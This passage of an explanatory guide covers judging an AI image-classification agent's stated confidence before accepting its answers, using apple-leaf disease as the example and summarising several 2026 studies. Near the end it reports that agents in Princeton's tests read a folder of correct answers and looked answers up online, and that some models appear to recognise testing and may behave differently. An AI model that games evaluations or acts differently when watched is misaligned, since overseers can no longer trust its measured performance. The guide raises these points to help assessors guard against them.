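| Plus consistent but not confident | 88% | 10.9% | 69% |
| Plus confident but not consistent | 96% | 12.5% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 14.0% | 100% |

With a maximum error rate of 12%, the assessor could accept 88% of the leaves. An uninformative ranking would give an error rate of 14% however many leaves the assessor accepted. A perfect ranking would keep the error rate at zero until the assessor had accepted 86% of the leaves.

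Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. In the ten-leaf log at the start, accepting answers with a confidence of 0.85 or more gives 3 errors in 8, or 37.5%. Accepting only those at 0.95 gives 2 errors in 5, or 40%.

The curve is almost flat when an agent's confidence hardly varies. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on images of bowel tissue. The model stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and its AUROC was 0.499 on the validation images and 0.528 on images from another source. Ranking the answers by predicted class alone worked better on both sets. An assessor whose agent nearly always states 0.95 should check whether its "healthy" answers are right more often than its "rust" answers and, if so, group the leaves by predicted class.

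Better scoring helps, but current methods still fall far short of ranking answers perfectly. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, had models answer questions about images and return crops as evidence. They trained a small second model to score whether the answer was right, whether the crops showed the relevant area, and whether the crops supported the answer. One of their test sets contains questions that people wrote to fool AI models. The table shows how many of those questions each model could answer with an error rate of at most 10%.

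| | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| Share accepted, untrained scoring | 0% | 0% |
| Share accepted, trained to score correctness only | 3.8% | 32.5% |
| Share accepted, trained to score the evidence too | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Share accepted with a perfect ranking | 80% | 90% |

The last row follows from the accuracies, because a perfect ranking would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until they made up 10% of the accepted answers.

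A single threshold can also accept some kinds of image much more often than others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three zero-shot image models on pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's top two class scores and set a threshold to accept about 80% of the images. The acceptance rate for the least accepted combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Swapping the backgrounds also changed the models' confidence.

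Using the top score alone reduced the difference in acceptance rates to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, it reduced the difference much less and raised the error rate by about 4 points. An assessor should therefore compare acceptance and error rates across orchards and cameras before choosing a threshold.

### A trust score fitted to a model judge

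*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a system, TrustBench, that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. TrustBench first collects the agent's answers to a set of practice questions, along with its stated confidence in each. A small language model, Llama 3.2 8B, scores the answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency. TrustBench then uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, to convert each stated confidence into the score that answers with that confidence usually receive.

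This method calibrates the agent's confidence against the judge's approval, and both are only proxies for correctness. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the answers that the agent gave with a confidence of 0.95, but a pathologist would approve only 70%. The fitted curve would turn 0.95 into 0.90, when the right figure is 0.70. The practice questions came from sets with known answers, such as the medical exam questions in MedQA, so the researchers could have fitted the curve to actual correctness.

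Even a calibration curve fitted to correct labels can't improve the ranking of the answers. If it lowers every score of 0.95 to 0.70, the right and wrong answers that scored 0.95 will all score 0.70.

In its decisions, TrustBench gives the converted confidence a weight of 0.3 and gives 0.7 to other checks, such as whether the agent's citations are sound and its information is current. Sharma and colleagues report that the full system cut harmful actions by 87%, while the converted confidence alone reduced them only marginally. Applying one field's checks to questions from another raised the rate of harmful actions by 25% to 35%. The paper describes wrongly blocked actions as minimal but gives no rate, so a reader can't place the system on a curve of errors against actions allowed.

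### A reliability score that leaves out accuracy

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is a public dashboard that scores 15 agents on web research and simulated customer service, not on images. It reports accuracy separately from an overall reliability score. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 60.3% and an overall reliability of 0.81 on airline customer-service tasks. A reader could easily mistake the 0.81 for the agent's accuracy.

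The formula is in the paper behind the dashboard, by Rabanser and colleagues. Overall reliability is the plain average of three scores:

$$\frac{0.804\ (\text{consistency}) + 0.695\ (\text{predictability}) + 0.922\ (\text{robustness})}{3} = 0.81.$$

Consistency measures whether the agent's results, steps and costs vary between runs. Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones, so an agent that is equally inaccurate under both gets the maximum score. Predictability is one minus the Brier score.

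An inaccurate agent can therefore score very well on reliability. For example, an agent might always succeed on the same 10% of tasks, always fail on the rest, take the same steps each time and state a confidence of 0.1 on every task. It would score 1 for consistency, 1 for robustness and 0.91 for predictability, giving an overall reliability of 0.97. In the real rankings, two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% both have an overall reliability of 0.76.

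The overall score also leaves out AUROC, which matters most for choosing which answers to accept. GPT-5.2's AUROC was 0.567, not much better than chance, although the formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties and may understate it. If GPT-5.2 had stated a confidence of 0.603 on every task, its predictability would have been 0.76 instead of 0.695. The newer GPT-5.5 did better in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, with an accuracy of 79.5%, an overall reliability of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.720, but these figures come from only 26 tasks, each run five times.

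Rabanser and colleagues kept accuracy separate because they wanted to show whether agents were becoming more dependable as well as more capable. They advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their purpose. They also leave safety out of the average, because averaging can hide rare but severe failures. A cooperative could likewise set a separate limit on missed cases of a disease it must legally report.

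### When a profile expires

A profile describes one version of a model, under one prompt, on one kind of image. If any of these changes, the old figures may no longer hold.

| Change | What it may affect | How to renew the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | accuracy, confidence and consistency | rerun the labelled images |
| Prompt | accuracy, confidence and consistency | rerun the labelled images |
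| Camera | the appearance of every leaf | label a new random sample |
| Season | symptoms, growth stages and class mix | label a new random sample |
| Mix of classes | how often each predicted class is right | label a new sample, or reweight if the new mix is known |

A change in the mix of classes can move answers across the acceptance threshold even if the agent recognises scabbed and healthy leaves as well as before. Suppose the agent labels 95% of scabbed leaves and 10% of healthy leaves "scab". If half the leaves have scab, its "scab" answers are right 90% of the time. If only a tenth have scab, they are right 51% of the time. An assessor who still relied on last season's 90% would accept "scab" answers that are wrong almost half the time.

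An agent can also fail on some classes after the images change, even if its average remains good. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, used ordinary photographs to set thresholds for three zero-shot models, so that each returned a list of candidate classes meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On sketches of the same things, the lists included the right class about 86% of the time overall. But for 10% to 12% of the classes, they included it less than 70% of the time, and for the worst classes they never did.

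None of the measures Sharma and Dutta computed on the photographs helped much in predicting which classes would fail. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the photographs didn't fix the problem either. Similarly, last season's profile may not show which disease the agent will misread this season.

Test conditions can also make a profile misleading. While auditing their web-research tests, the Princeton researchers found that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had looked up answers online. An agent could similarly read the label of a leaf photograph from a filename such as scab_0412.jpg, so the assessor should replace such names with random ones and turn off web search.

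Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so an agent may behave differently in ordinary use. An assessor can reduce this risk by mixing labelled leaf images into ordinary folders.

### A one-page reporting form

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the two error figures described in the previous section, along with the share of accepted errors in which every repeat gave the same wrong answer. If the filter accepts only unanimous answers, this share is always 100% and adds no information. The form below therefore includes only the two error figures, filled in for the folder of 5,000 leaves.

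| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | full model version, settings and date; prompt P3 |
| Images | 5,000 apple leaves, one orchard, one camera, this season |
| Unusable replies | none; any would have gone to review |
| Labels used | 200 leaves from this folder, chosen at random in proportion to group size |
| Who labelled them | one pathologist, who did not see the agent's answers |
| Assumptions | the four classes cover every leaf; the pathologist's labels are correct; the reviewer is wrong on 5% of checked leaves (not yet measured) |
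| Costs | \$1 per review, \$10 per wrong class |
| Acceptance rule, fixed before labelling | stated confidence of 0.90 or more, and the same class under four prompts |
| Overall error rate | 14% (28 of 200), margin ±4.6 points |
| Share of leaves accepted | 80% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 10% (16 of 160), range 6% to 16% |
| Share of all errors that pass the filter | 57% (16 of 28), range 39% to 73% |
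| Decision | accept 4,000 leaves, review 1,000 |
| Expires | at the end of the season, or with any change of model, prompt or camera |
| Next check | 60 random labels from the next folder |

The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. With these costs, the cooperative should accept a group if its error rate is below 15%, and the range for the accepted answers extends slightly above that. Even if the true rate were 15.6%, accepting the 4,000 leaves would cost only about \$240 more than reviewing them.

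The assessor can add a row for each disease, but should leave a row blank if it has too few labels. Sahoo and colleagues don't report an error rate for any group with fewer than 25 accepted images, which is a sensible minimum here too. If nobody has labelled any leaves from the folder, the three error rows should either stay blank or give figures from a named reference set, with the reason for thinking they still apply.
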